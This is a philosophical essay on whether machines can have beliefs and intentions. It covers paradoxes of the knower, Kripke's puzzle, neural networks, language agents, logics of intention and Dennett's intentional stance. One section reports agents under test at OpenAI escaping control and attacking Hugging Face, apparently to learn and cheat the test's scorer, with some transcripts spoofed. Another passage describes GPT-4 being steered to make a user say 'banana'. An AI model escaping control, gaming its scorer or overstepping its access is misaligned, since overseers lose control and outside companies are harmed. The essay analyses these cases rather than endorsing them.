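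Many logicians concluded that belief can't be a predicate of sentences and must be an operator, as it is in possible-worlds semantics. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, explains that a predicate, unlike an operator, makes a sentence out of a name. "Not" attaches directly to a sentence without naming it, so it seems to offer no way of constructing S. Grim argues, however, that switching to operators isn't enough to escape the paradox. Perlis, in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, likewise finds that logics with belief operators, which avoided the paradox because their languages were weaker, are no safer once they have equal powers of self-reference.

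That weakness limits anyone programming a computer to reason about what others believe. As Bolander points out, an ordinary operator can't attach to a variable, so it gives us no direct way to say "agent 1 believes that agent 1 knows *everything* agent 2 knows". We can say this easily with a predicate. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque found in 1988 that we can keep the predicate if we apply the axioms only to "regular" sentences, in which "believes" applies only to particular sentences, never to variables. "The agent knows Mike's telephone number" is regular. "The user believes that the system only utters what it believes" is not, although a designer might well want it. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus later proposed a looser restriction that allows such sentences.

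Others change the principles instead of restricting them. *A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes* sorts sentences into levels, so that a belief report never falls within its own range. It argues that we need the levels anyway, since the truth conditions of a report that could be one of its own instances would depend on the report itself. Gorbow does without levels by replacing "if Ann knows 'p', then p" with "if Ann knows a sentence, that sentence is true", where "true" is a separate predicate. To get the contradiction, we would have to infer S from "S is true", and the liar paradox shows that we can't assume this inference holds for every sentence. According to *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023), we can also restore consistency by weakening the assumption that the knower knows its own truthfulness, while keeping the principle that what it knows is true.

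The paradoxes limit what an ideal reasoner could be like, and they are a serious problem for anyone who writes down axioms for one, but they give us no reason to think it contradictory that some machine believes some sentence. Take a program whose "beliefs" are the sentences in a certain file, and let S be "S is not in the file". We can open the file and check whether S is there. If it is, the file contains a falsehood, and if it isn't, the file lacks a truth. Neither outcome is paradoxical. Thomason's result implies that no file can satisfy all five assumptions, but Ann doesn't satisfy the assumptions either, and no actual file would come close anyway, because arithmetic has infinitely many theorems.

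### Pierre and London

Saul Kripke's 1979 puzzle concerns an ordinary believer, Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French. He hears wonderful things about a city called "Londres" and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours without using a dictionary. He now says "London is not pretty", but he hasn't withdrawn what he said in French, because he doesn't realise that Londres is the city he lives in.

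Kripke assumes two principles. The first is that a normal speaker who, on reflection, sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it says. The second is that the translation of a true sentence is true. Together they imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty, but the first alone implies that he believes that London is not pretty. We can't blame these contradictory ascriptions on substitution, because we never replaced one name with another in a belief report. Kripke's second example doesn't need translation either. Peter hears of a pianist named Paderewski and a politician named Paderewski, and doesn't realize they are the same man because he doubts that politicians are musical. He assents to "Paderewski has musical talent" when he is thinking of the pianist, and denies it when he is thinking of the politician.

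An inner-sentence theorist can explain Pierre's state by supposing that Pierre has two inner names for London, one he acquired from conversation in French and one from living in the city. One of his inner sentences means that the city is pretty and another means that it isn't, but because they contain different names, neither is the negation of the other, and he couldn't discover the conflict by logic alone. Naive Russellians can use this to explain what it means to believe a proposition and its negation in different "ways". Both ascriptions are true by Fodor's definition.

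Kripke would not have been content with this. He insisted on asking whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, and pointed out that Pierre might be a brilliant logician who would never let a contradiction pass. The theorist has to answer that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty, and that the words "believes that London is pretty" don't distinguish between his two inner names for the city. This is plausible, but it means that an ordinary belief report leaves out part of what explains behaviour. If we were told only that Pierre believes London is pretty, we would expect him to be pleased with his new home.

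Something similar can happen in the shop's database. If Maria ticks "yes, send me offers" when she signs up for the second time, the system has her down as both refusing offers and wanting them. A clerk who reports both is describing two entries accurately, and he would fix the problem by merging them.

### Networks with no visible sentences

We can read the database's entries, but many machines have no such entries. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small neural network to judge whether sentences were true. It had sixteen input units, four units in a middle layer and one output unit. The input was a coded sentence such as "dogs have fur". Training adjusted the strengths of the connections between units until the output was right for all sixteen sentences. They then trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, "fish have eggs". Its connection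 strengths differed from the first network's throughout. No single connection or group of connections had been added to store the fact about fish.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that our ordinary notion of belief requires beliefs to be more separate than this. If Ann had two reasons for going to the office, to read her mail and to see a colleague, we think it makes sense to ask which of the corresponding beliefs led her to go on a particular morning, even if either would have been enough. In the network, every connection takes part in every answer, so it seems to make no sense to ask which stored fact produced a given answer. They concluded that *if* human memory works like this, there are no such things as beliefs.

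One reply is to look at the activity of the middle units instead of the connections. When the network processes "dogs have fur", these units settle into a particular pattern, and similar sentences may produce similar patterns. The pattern could be the separate state that is missing according to the argument. But it lasts only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas Ann believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep. We could say that the lasting belief is the network's tendency to produce the pattern, but that tendency depends on the same connections as all the network's other tendencies, so the original difficulty remains.

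Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by supposing that the two thoughts are inner sentences built from the same parts. If a network has the same ability, perhaps it has such sentences too, at a level of description that a list of connection strengths doesn't reveal. *The best game in town* argues that the case for a language of thought has grown stronger since Fodor set it out in 1975. Critics answer that much of the evidence for separate, recombinable parts comes from language, and that thoughts may not be built like sentences. Others deny that belief requires inner sentences, holding that what matters is how the whole system tends to behave.

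I find the network argument more worrying for Fodor than for machine belief in general. Even if it succeeds, "this network believes that dogs have fur" would be false but still understandable, like "there is phlogiston in this flask." The argument also wouldn't separate machines from people, since it started as an argument about human memory. Today's chatbots run on far larger networks, and we need experiments that examine their internal activity to find out whether they contain anything like separate beliefs.

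### Agents that keep their memories in English

Some systems add readable sentences to a network. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss what they call language agents, which combine a language model with text files and a program that controls how the model uses them. Their main example is a set of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town, Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory, and the program records its observations as English sentences in a "memory stream". The language model rates the importance of the memories, picks out those relevant to the present situation, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. The program adds these conclusions and plans to the stream. One agent, whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting residents and asking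 what they would like to do at the party, and it used their answers in its planning.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test these agents against three conditions from Fodor. First, belief states must be capable of being true or false, as English sentences are. Second, they must have causal powers, and the presence of these sentences in the file affects what the agent does. Third, the common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them, and we can predict much of the agent's behaviour in the usual way, by considering what it wants and what it has observed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents satisfy the language of thought hypothesis, and that "their language of thought is English!"

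The causal condition is easier to check here than in Ann's case, because a researcher can delete a sentence from the file, run the agent again and see what changes. The condition also answers the objection that Ann's diary contains English sentences but believes nothing. The diary sits in a drawer, while the agent's program consults the memory stream whenever it makes a plan. But a sentence in the stream may never be retrieved, or it may reach the model without affecting the output. Whether a particular entry works as a belief depends partly on a neural network whose workings are hard to read, so storing sentences as text doesn't remove the problem that Ramsey, Stich and Garon raised.

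The first condition is more doubtful, at least on the view in Fodor's 1980 essay. "Robin Roberts, who won 28" is also in English, and Fodor thought that the machine that printed it had referred to nobody. A language agent has a better claim to refer to things than the baseball machine, because its sentences result from what happens around it and guide what it does next. "The café is open" might be about the simulated café in Smallville, and true of it. If those connections are enough to give the sentence a meaning for the agent, the meaning comes from them and not from the English spelling.

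This becomes clearer if the program stores the negation of every sentence it receives, then negates each stored sentence again before passing it to the language model. When the agent observes that the café is open, the file contains "the café is not open", but the model receives "the café is open" and the agent walks over for coffee. The agent behaves exactly as before, but anyone who read its beliefs directly from the file would get every one wrong.

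## Intention, and why the description of the act matters

When a Smallville agent walks to the café, we might say that it believes the café is open and intends to get a coffee. Reports of intention fail the truth-table test just as belief reports do, but they also raise a difficulty that belief reports don't. A perfect reasoner who believes p and sees that q follows will also believe q, so logical omniscience is at least a recognisable ideal for belief. But she can intend p and see that q follows without intending q. Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling, for example, may know that it will hurt without intending to be hurt.

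### One act, several descriptions

Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in her 1957 book *Intention* that a single action has many descriptions. A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. If he doesn't know whose plank it is, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank. If we asked him why he was sawing Smith's plank, he would say he hadn't realised he was. For Anscombe, this answer shows that his action isn't intentional under that description.

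Substitution fails here too, but now the descriptions all apply to something that actually happened. Suppose a warehouse robot puts down a box and crushes a cable in one movement. We can't answer "did it do that on purpose?" until we say which description of the movement we mean.

Anscombe took intentional action as the basic case. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts from plans for the future. Once we have settled on a plan, our other plans have to fit around it, so our intentions should be consistent with each other and with what we believe. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. I can want to play basketball and finish a paper today while knowing that I can't do both, but it would be irrational to intend both.

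Bratman uses an example to separate intending to do something from doing it intentionally. Someone plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chances of hitting one. He hits the first target through skill, so he hits it intentionally. If this required him to intend to hit it, then he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying just as hard to hit that one. He would then have had two intentions that he knew couldn't both succeed, although his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that the player must have intended something, but not necessarily to hit the first target.

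### Two bombers

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman compares two bombers. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school in order to demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory next to the school, and knows that the explosion will kill the children. Both expect the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them.

The difference shows in how they plan. Terror Bomber has to work out when the children will be in school, while Strategic Bomber doesn't. If a troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has a reason to call it off. If the factory explodes and the children survive, Terror Bomber has failed and may try again, but Strategic Bomber has done what he intended.

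A logic of intention therefore has to block the inference from "A intends p" and "A believes that p will bring about q" to "A intends q". In *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque try to do this by defining intention in terms of belief, goals and persistence, and they claim that their logic shows how agents can avoid intending all the side effects they foresee.

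### Does persistence block side effects?

Each agent in their logic has two sets of possible worlds, and each world is a whole course of events. The first set contains the worlds compatible with what the agent believes, as in Hintikka's account. The second contains the worlds the agent has chosen, and it must lie inside the first, so an agent can't choose a future that it believes won't happen. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), set out the definitions. In words, an agent has a *persistent goal* that p if:

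1. it believes that p is not true yet;
2. in every world it has chosen, p is false now and becomes true later;
3. it won't give up the choice in condition 2 before it believes that p has come true or never will.

To intend p is to have a persistent goal of bringing p about by an action that fits what one had in mind. This definition handles an example of Chisholm's, in which a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes him so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead and has killed him, but he hasn't carried out his intention, because running him over was not part of any course of events he had chosen.

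Suppose that Ann is on her way to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. She meets the first condition for having a persistent goal of being in pain, because she isn't in pain yet and knows it. She also meets the second, because the dentist fills her tooth in every world she has chosen, and filling it hurts in every world compatible with her beliefs. But she fails the third, because if a nurse offers her an anaesthetic, she will stop expecting pain and choose a painless filling, without believing that she has already had the pain or that she will never be in pain. Being in pain is therefore not a persistent goal of hers, so she doesn't intend it.

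But if no nurse appears, Ann expects the pain until she feels it, so she never gives up the expectation early, and she meets all three conditions. The requirement that she have the right action in mind doesn't help, because she expects the same visit to produce both the filling and the pain. Whether Ann intends to be in pain as she sits in the waiting room would then depend on whether a nurse later comes in, which can't be right. Creel and colleagues admit that the theory blocks side effects "for the wrong reasons" and that some of the problem remains in their revision.

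Creel and colleagues were mainly responding to other criticisms, by Munindar Singh. One was that, on the original definitions, nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes isn't true yet, but a lumberjack who has just swung his axe believes he has just swung it. They reply by tying each action to an outcome the agent expects from it. The lumberjack intends his second swing to make a deeper cut than his first. Their repair describes the two swings differently, as Anscombe might have suggested.

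In *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) also considered logics in which the future branches. These logics let us ask what Ann *would* do if a nurse offered an anaesthetic, even if no nurse ever does.

### Varying one outcome in a causal model

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent definition for artificial agents, based on an explicit what-if test. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

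To apply the definition, we need a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and how each depends on the others. It also has to include how good each result is for Bob. Ward and colleagues give no figures, so suppose that the payout is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 3, and he doesn't care about the car. We hold one outcome fixed as it would be if he started the fire, and calculate what doing nothing would then be worth to him.

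| What Bob does | What we guarantee | Result for Bob | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts the fire | nothing | loses the garage, gets the payout | 7 |
| Nothing | nothing | keeps the garage, no payout | 0 |
| Nothing | the payout | keeps the garage, gets the payout | 10 |
| Nothing | the garage burns | loses the garage, gets the payout | 7 |
| Nothing | Alice's car is destroyed | keeps the garage, no payout | 0 |

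If we guarantee either the payout or the burning of the garage, doing nothing is at least as good as starting the fire, so Bob intends both, the second as a means to the first. If we guarantee only the destruction of the car, doing nothing is worse, so he doesn't intend that. Guaranteeing both the payout and the car's destruction would also make doing nothing better, but the car's destruction adds nothing to the explanation. The definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make doing nothing at least as good. It has to allow sets because someone might give to charity for several reasons, none of which would have been enough alone.

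This test handles Ann's filling without a nurse. If she were going to be in pain anyway, staying at home would still leave her with a bad tooth, so she doesn't intend the pain.

The test also depends on which alternatives we consider. Peet (2022), in *Contrastive Intentions*, argues that intention always relates an agent to an action and an alternative. It sounds wrong to say that Ann intends to have a painful afternoon, but more acceptable to say that she intends to have one rather than lose the tooth. Ward and colleagues compare the agent's action with a set of alternatives, and for a machine somebody has to decide what belongs in that set.

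The model is supposed to represent what the agent believes, so it can contain the uncle and the pedestrian as two different people. Because we usually can't read a machine's beliefs, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which we change the machine's real surroundings and see whether it acts differently. They apply it to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. One program kept running right when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin hadn't been its reason for running. A program trained with coins in many places changed course, so it counts as having intended to get the coin.

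The door-shutting robot M passes this test with a single bit of memory. If somebody else shuts the door and M looks, it stays on its charger, so it counts as intending to get the door shut. If M doesn't look, it sets off across the room, and the test would imply that it had no such intention, even though it just hasn't detected that the door is shut. Ward and colleagues recognise that the behavioural version applies to a very broad range of systems. They prove that it agrees with the original definition for an agent that always chooses the best policy after such changes and switches only when it gains by switching, but M is not such an agent.

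In Ward and colleagues' own most awkward case, a user asks GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it does so. When the user adds that he already knows how to make C-4, it refuses. Guaranteeing that the user has this knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so GPT-4 apparently intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it resembles the man who didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention made it care more about avoiding harm. In a conversation, we can often guarantee an outcome only by telling the model about it, which may give the model a new description of what it is doing.

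### Is a chatbot doing only one thing?

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, argues that a chatbot has many beliefs but only one basic desire. On his generous standard, a system has an attitude if treating it as rational and ascribing that attitude to it helps us predict what it does. ChatGPT told him that the novelist Balzac married in Berdychiv, and then said that Balzac's bride was there that day and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by crediting the program with a belief about where the wedding took place.

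Frankish's standard tells us to ascribe the desires a system ought to have, given its needs, and a chatbot has no needs that informing or advising us would satisfy. But without some desire it would have no reason to say anything. Frankish compares it to a chess computer, which we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys winning. He proposes that a chatbot wants to play the "chat game", which requires responses that are cooperative by human standards. On this view, it performs only one type of intentional action, making moves in this game, and doesn't assert, advise or warn.

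One reply is that a single basic desire can lead to many kinds of intentional action. A help-desk worker may care only about her wages and still intend to tell a caller how to reset his password, because that is how she earns them. Ward and colleagues gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. In a second version, the user's question already suggested a banana, and GPT-4 agreed. In a third, the user suggested an apple, and GPT-4 again hinted at a banana. This is evidence that it was aiming to affect the user as well as to give a suitable reply.

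Frankish can say that the instruction only changed the rules of the game. He allows desires that serve the desire to play, but only desires to produce the text that each move requires. The question is then whether "getting the user to say 'banana'" describes something GPT-4 intended or only an effect of its moves. GPT-4 responded differently to "banana" and "apple", which suggests that it intended this. Frankish also argues that we ascribe more desires to people because what they say is connected with so much else that they do. That contrast is weaker for AI agents that run programs and gain access to other computers.

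### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour for the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

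"The agents intended to find out how the scorer worked" could therefore be true while "the agents intended to harm Hugging Face" is false, although the same actions did both. If the agents broke in to get information about the scorer, they intended the break-in as a means, just as Bob intended to burn his garage, so it wasn't a side effect. But they may not have thought of it as breaking into a real company's computers.

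The agents' behavior after an early success is some evidence about their aims. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three researchers, writes that the agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. If they had only been looking for a way to cheat, they would have stopped on the first day. They may still have wanted to understand the scorer only to get a better score. Researchers could check this by repeating the test in a sealed copy of the environment, giving some agents the scorer's code and guaranteeing others full marks. If the agents with the code left the copy of Hugging Face alone, that would support METR's explanation. If guaranteed marks also stopped the attack, the agents probably wanted to understand the scorer to get the marks.

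What the agents wrote is less reliable evidence, because noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Public opinion is not a good guide either. *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) argues that people's attitude to a side effect can influence whether they think someone produced it intentionally, so people who are angry about the attack may be too quick to call the harm intentional.

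At least one agent described the attack as its victim might have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that refused to take part because it thought another agent had uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face. We can't tell from this how the agents that did take part thought of what they were doing. Researchers could repeat the test and tell the agents that the computers belong to a real company. If the agents then stopped, perhaps they hadn't thought of it as an attack on a company before. But, as with the C-4 instructions, they might have known all along and become more cautious only when someone mentioned it.

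## Dennett's intentional stance

The experiments proposed for OpenAI's agents all test what the agents would do if they believed or wanted one thing instead of another. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of belief on predictions of this kind. According to his theory, we can predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and if the predictions are good enough, it really does have those beliefs and desires.

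### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers someone playing chess against a computer who wants to predict its next move. One way is to trace the electricity through its circuits. Dennett calls this the *physical stance*, in which we use a thing's physical state and the laws of nature to predict what it will do. This would work in principle, but a chess computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. We mostly take the physical stance when something has broken or is about to, as when we predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in.

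From the *design stance*, we assume that the thing will work as its designers meant it to. Someone who has the program can find the move by following its instructions by hand, without knowing anything about transistors. Similarly, we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction fails if the clock is broken.

Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. A human opponent does better to work out the best move, given the rules, the aim of winning and the computer's information about the position, and expect the computer to make it. This is the *intentional stance*. It assumes that the computer is well designed as well as in working order, so the prediction can fail if the program has a weakness.

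We can take different stances towards one machine without contradicting ourselves. A chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, its programmer takes the design stance and its repairer takes the physical stance. "Its circuits compute truth-functions" and "it wants to save its rook" are therefore compatible descriptions.

Dennett argues that even if we say the chess computer possesses information rather than beliefs, we must mean something very close to believing. A man who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read possesses the information in it, in a sense, but we can't use that information to predict what he will do. The computer must possess information in a stronger sense than this.

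### Which beliefs to ascribe

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the procedure:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, in the same way.
4. Predict that it will do what furthers its desires if its beliefs are true.

In the second step, we ascribe to the thing beliefs in the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. Somebody sitting in a room will usually know whether the room is on fire, but not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will mostly mention true ones. A man might falsely believe that there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one and that he is sitting a yard from the stool. We start by ascribing desires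 for food, comfort and the absence of pain to people, and desires for checkmate and winning pieces to the chess computer. Frankish followed this rule in arguing that a chatbot, which has no needs, wants only to play the chat game.

We also have to assume that the thing draws conclusions. If a mouse can see a cat through one hole and cheese through another, we expect it to go for the cheese. But we can't predict anything from "the mouse believes there is a cat on the left" and "the mouse wants to avoid cats" if the mouse might fail to combine the belief with the desire. Dennett therefore starts by assuming perfect rationality, and lowers his estimate of the thing's rationality when it makes mistakes.

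Dennett accepts that there is a circle here, because we need to know what something wants to infer its beliefs from its behaviour, and we need to know its beliefs to infer what it wants. But he thinks that an animal's needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well are enough to get us started, even with creatures on another planet.

### From a useful method to a theory of belief

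In 1971 Dennett defined intentional systems without claiming that they really have beliefs. He was happy to let people call the computer's states "belief-analogues", since the predictions would be the same. Ten years later he claimed that anything the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, a believer is simply a system whose behaviour we can predict from that stance, reliably and in large amounts.

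Dennett wanted to avoid choosing between two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person. On the other, it is like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. He holds that beliefs are objective, but that we can detect them only by taking the intentional stance and checking how well it predicts behaviour. He compares this with astrology. If horoscopes did predict some people's behaviour, we could call those people "astrological systems", and it would be a fact about them that astrology worked. As far as we know, there are no astrological systems, whereas intentional systems are common.

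They may even be too common. Dennett says the strategy works on clams, which won't relax their grip until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and on apple trees, which can be more or less cautious about concluding that it is spring. It also works on lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best.

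### McCarthy's thermostat

The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar proposal in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He thought that such ascriptions are perhaps never logically required, even for people.

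McCarthy's simplest example is a thermostat. It can have three beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. It has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it has beliefs. McCarthy knew that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need numbers if we only dealt with empty collections and single things, but arithmetic would be more complicated without 0 and 1. Likewise, a general theory of belief may be simpler if it includes thermostats.

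It is less clear that the thermostat meets McCarthy's condition for legitimacy, which requires a belief report to give the same information about a machine as it gives about a person. If we hear that Ann believes the room is too cold, we learn that she may turn up the heating, put on a jumper, shut the window or complain. If we hear the same about the thermostat, we learn only that it will send a signal to the boiler, which is a small part of what we would learn about Ann.

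McCarthy and Dennett also differ about the role of a machine's internal workings in ascribing beliefs to it. McCarthy thought beliefs are easiest to ascribe when we know how the machine works and can say which of its states count as which beliefs, as we stipulated for the robot M's register. For Dennett, the internal workings matter only because they produce the behaviour.

### What the stance does with the logical problem

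In the first footnote of his 1971 paper, Dennett counts an idiom as intentional, for his purposes, if replacing a term with another term for the same thing can change whether a sentence containing the idiom is true. So his starting point is the feature that made belief reports look suspicious.

Suppose that the pawn on h2 will decide the game in thirty moves, but the computer looks only four moves ahead. "The computer believes that the pawn on h2 is worth very little" leads us to expect that it will give the pawn up for a small advantage, and it does. If we replaced "the pawn on h2" with "the pawn that will decide the game", the report would suggest that the computer had seen how the game would go and didn't care about losing. Both descriptions refer to the same pawn, but only the first helps us predict what the computer will do. This gives us a reason to keep a vocabulary in which substitution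 can fail. We have a similar reason to keep one that isn't truth-functional, because if we described everyone as believing exactly the truths, our belief reports wouldn't help us predict when an opponent was about to walk into a trap.

Dennett neither translates belief reports into sentences about circuits nor requires a machine to contain a sentence for each belief. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of an essay from the early 1980s, describes Dennett's example of a woman called Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally produces the same actions by a quite different method. We would ascribe the same beliefs to all three, and the ascriptions would predict their actions equally well. For Fodor, but not for Dennett, whether Sally shares Mary's beliefs depends on what Sally has stored and how she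 processes it.

Dennett also explains why beliefs seem like stored sentences. Language often forces us to be more precise than we were before we spoke. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many, though the customer's desire was never that exact. People do come to believe particular sentences, but Dennett thinks these are special cases and may be a bad guide to other beliefs.

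The intentional stance can't help us choose between two belief ascriptions that yield the same predictions. Stich asks whether a frog, when a fly passes, ought to believe that there is an insect on the right, that there is food there, or only that a flick of its tongue will bring it something tasty. Experiments can separate some of these. If the frog snaps just as readily at a pellet, and goes on doing so, "insect" begins to look too specific. But if two candidates would lead us to expect the same behaviour in every situation, Dennett can say that there is no fact about which is correct. People do many more things than frogs, so the stance lets us distinguish more finely among their beliefs. Hammurabi, for example, would have pointed at the evening sky for "Hesperus" and at the morning sky for "Phosphorus", an observable difference.

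### What makes a pattern real

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) answered the worry that beliefs are only useful fictions if we ascribe them in order to predict. He argued that a pattern is really there in some data if the data can be described in less space than it takes to list every item.

Suppose a string of 1,000 bits consists of ten 1s, then ten 0s, then ten 1s and so on, except that ten bits are wrong. To describe the string exactly, we state the rule and then list the ten errors. Each error takes about 10 bits to locate, because 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000, so the whole description needs little more than 100 bits. The pattern is real despite the errors, and it would be there even if nobody had noticed it. If a quarter of the bits were wrong, the best possible code would need over 800 bits, so the pattern would be faint. If half were wrong at random, no pattern would remain.

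Dennett thinks beliefs are patterns of this sort in behaviour. We can also use a description without the list of errors, which will sometimes be wrong but takes far less work. Chess players do this whenever they assume an opponent will see an obvious threat.

Dennett's main illustration is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns or stays on, and every other cell turns or stays off. Each cell's next state is therefore a truth-function of its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Yet some groups of cells behave like objects. A group of five called a glider, for example, moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows about gliders can predict where one will be without calculating each cell, as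 long as nothing gets in its way.

People have shown how to build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and similar patterns, so we could in principle build one that plays chess. We could then predict the behaviour of an enormous number of cells by working out a good chess move. Every basic event in such a world follows a truth-functional rule, but "it wants to save its rook" would still pick out a real pattern.

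Dennett calls his position a mild realism, between Fodor's theory of inner sentences and the denial that there are any beliefs. On his view, the patterns we describe as beliefs are as real as a glider in Conway's Game of Life, which consists only of cells but lets us make predictions we would otherwise have no time to make.

### People who reason badly

People are not perfectly rational, and Stich thinks this is a devastating problem for Dennett. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. But an ideally rational agent doesn't make mistakes in sums, so if believing means being such an agent, we can't say what the boy got wrong.

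In another of Stich's examples, a safety engineer fails to stop an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a sign of danger, but nobody knew that it followed until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the accident. We would excuse the engineer because he didn't believe the equation. The problem is again logical omniscience. An ideal reasoner would have believed the equation, so on Dennett's notion of belief the engineer believed it too, and he would wrongly lose his excuse.

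Stich finds two replies in Dennett's work. The "hard line" is that when people are irrational, we can no longer describe them coherently in terms of beliefs, and have to fall back on the design stance. This may be right about someone whose behaviour makes no sense at all, but it is wrong about a man who has miscalculated his bank balance, since it is clear what he believes and where he went wrong.

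The "soft line" is that we can begin with an ideal agent and then describe agents with particular defects, such as a poor memory or trouble with long division. Dennett doubted this. He thought that allowing a fixed amount of error in a theory of belief would be like adding a chess rule that permits up to k illegal moves per game. He later became more sympathetic and granted that we correct our predictions with what we have learned about people, but he insisted that the predictions still rest on an assumption of rationality. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) argues that an agent need only be minimally rational and can be imperfect at deduction. This standard would still rule out a mouse that never acts on anything it sees, but it wouldn't require a mouse to know any theorems.

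Stich also prefers the soft line, but would drop the ideal. On his view, we ascribe beliefs by comparing others with ourselves, which explains why bizarre mistakes make beliefs hard to ascribe and familiar ones don't. Oddly, though, this implies that a program that reasoned better than we do, by methods we couldn't follow, would be harder to credit with beliefs than one that made our mistakes.

He also rejects Dennett's appeal to evolution. An animal that falls ill once after eating something, and then avoids everything like it, may acquire many false beliefs about poison and live longer because of them. So natural selection doesn't guarantee that most of an animal's beliefs are true. In any case, computers aren't products of natural selection. Programmers choose a chess computer's goals, which makes them easier to identify than a frog's, but other programs may have no clear purpose to start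 from.

### Thermostats, lecterns and stockbrokers

Most people don't think a thermostat believes anything, and many take this as a reason to reject Dennett's theory. His answer begins with an even simpler object, a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This "predicts" that it won't move, but we knew that already, so taking the intentional stance gains us nothing.

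The thermostat is a harder case, because it does respond to its surroundings. Dennett replies that its connection to the world is too limited to give its states much content. With a different sensor and different wiring, the same device could control the water level in a tank, and nothing inside it would show the difference. If we gave it cameras, several ways of checking the temperature and the ability to order fuel, it would fit fewer situations, and its "beliefs" would be more definitely about a room. Dennett sees no sharp point at which such a device begins to have real beliefs. That is reasonable for a concept with vague borders, but it means that "does this machine believe anything?" may often have no yes-or-no answer.

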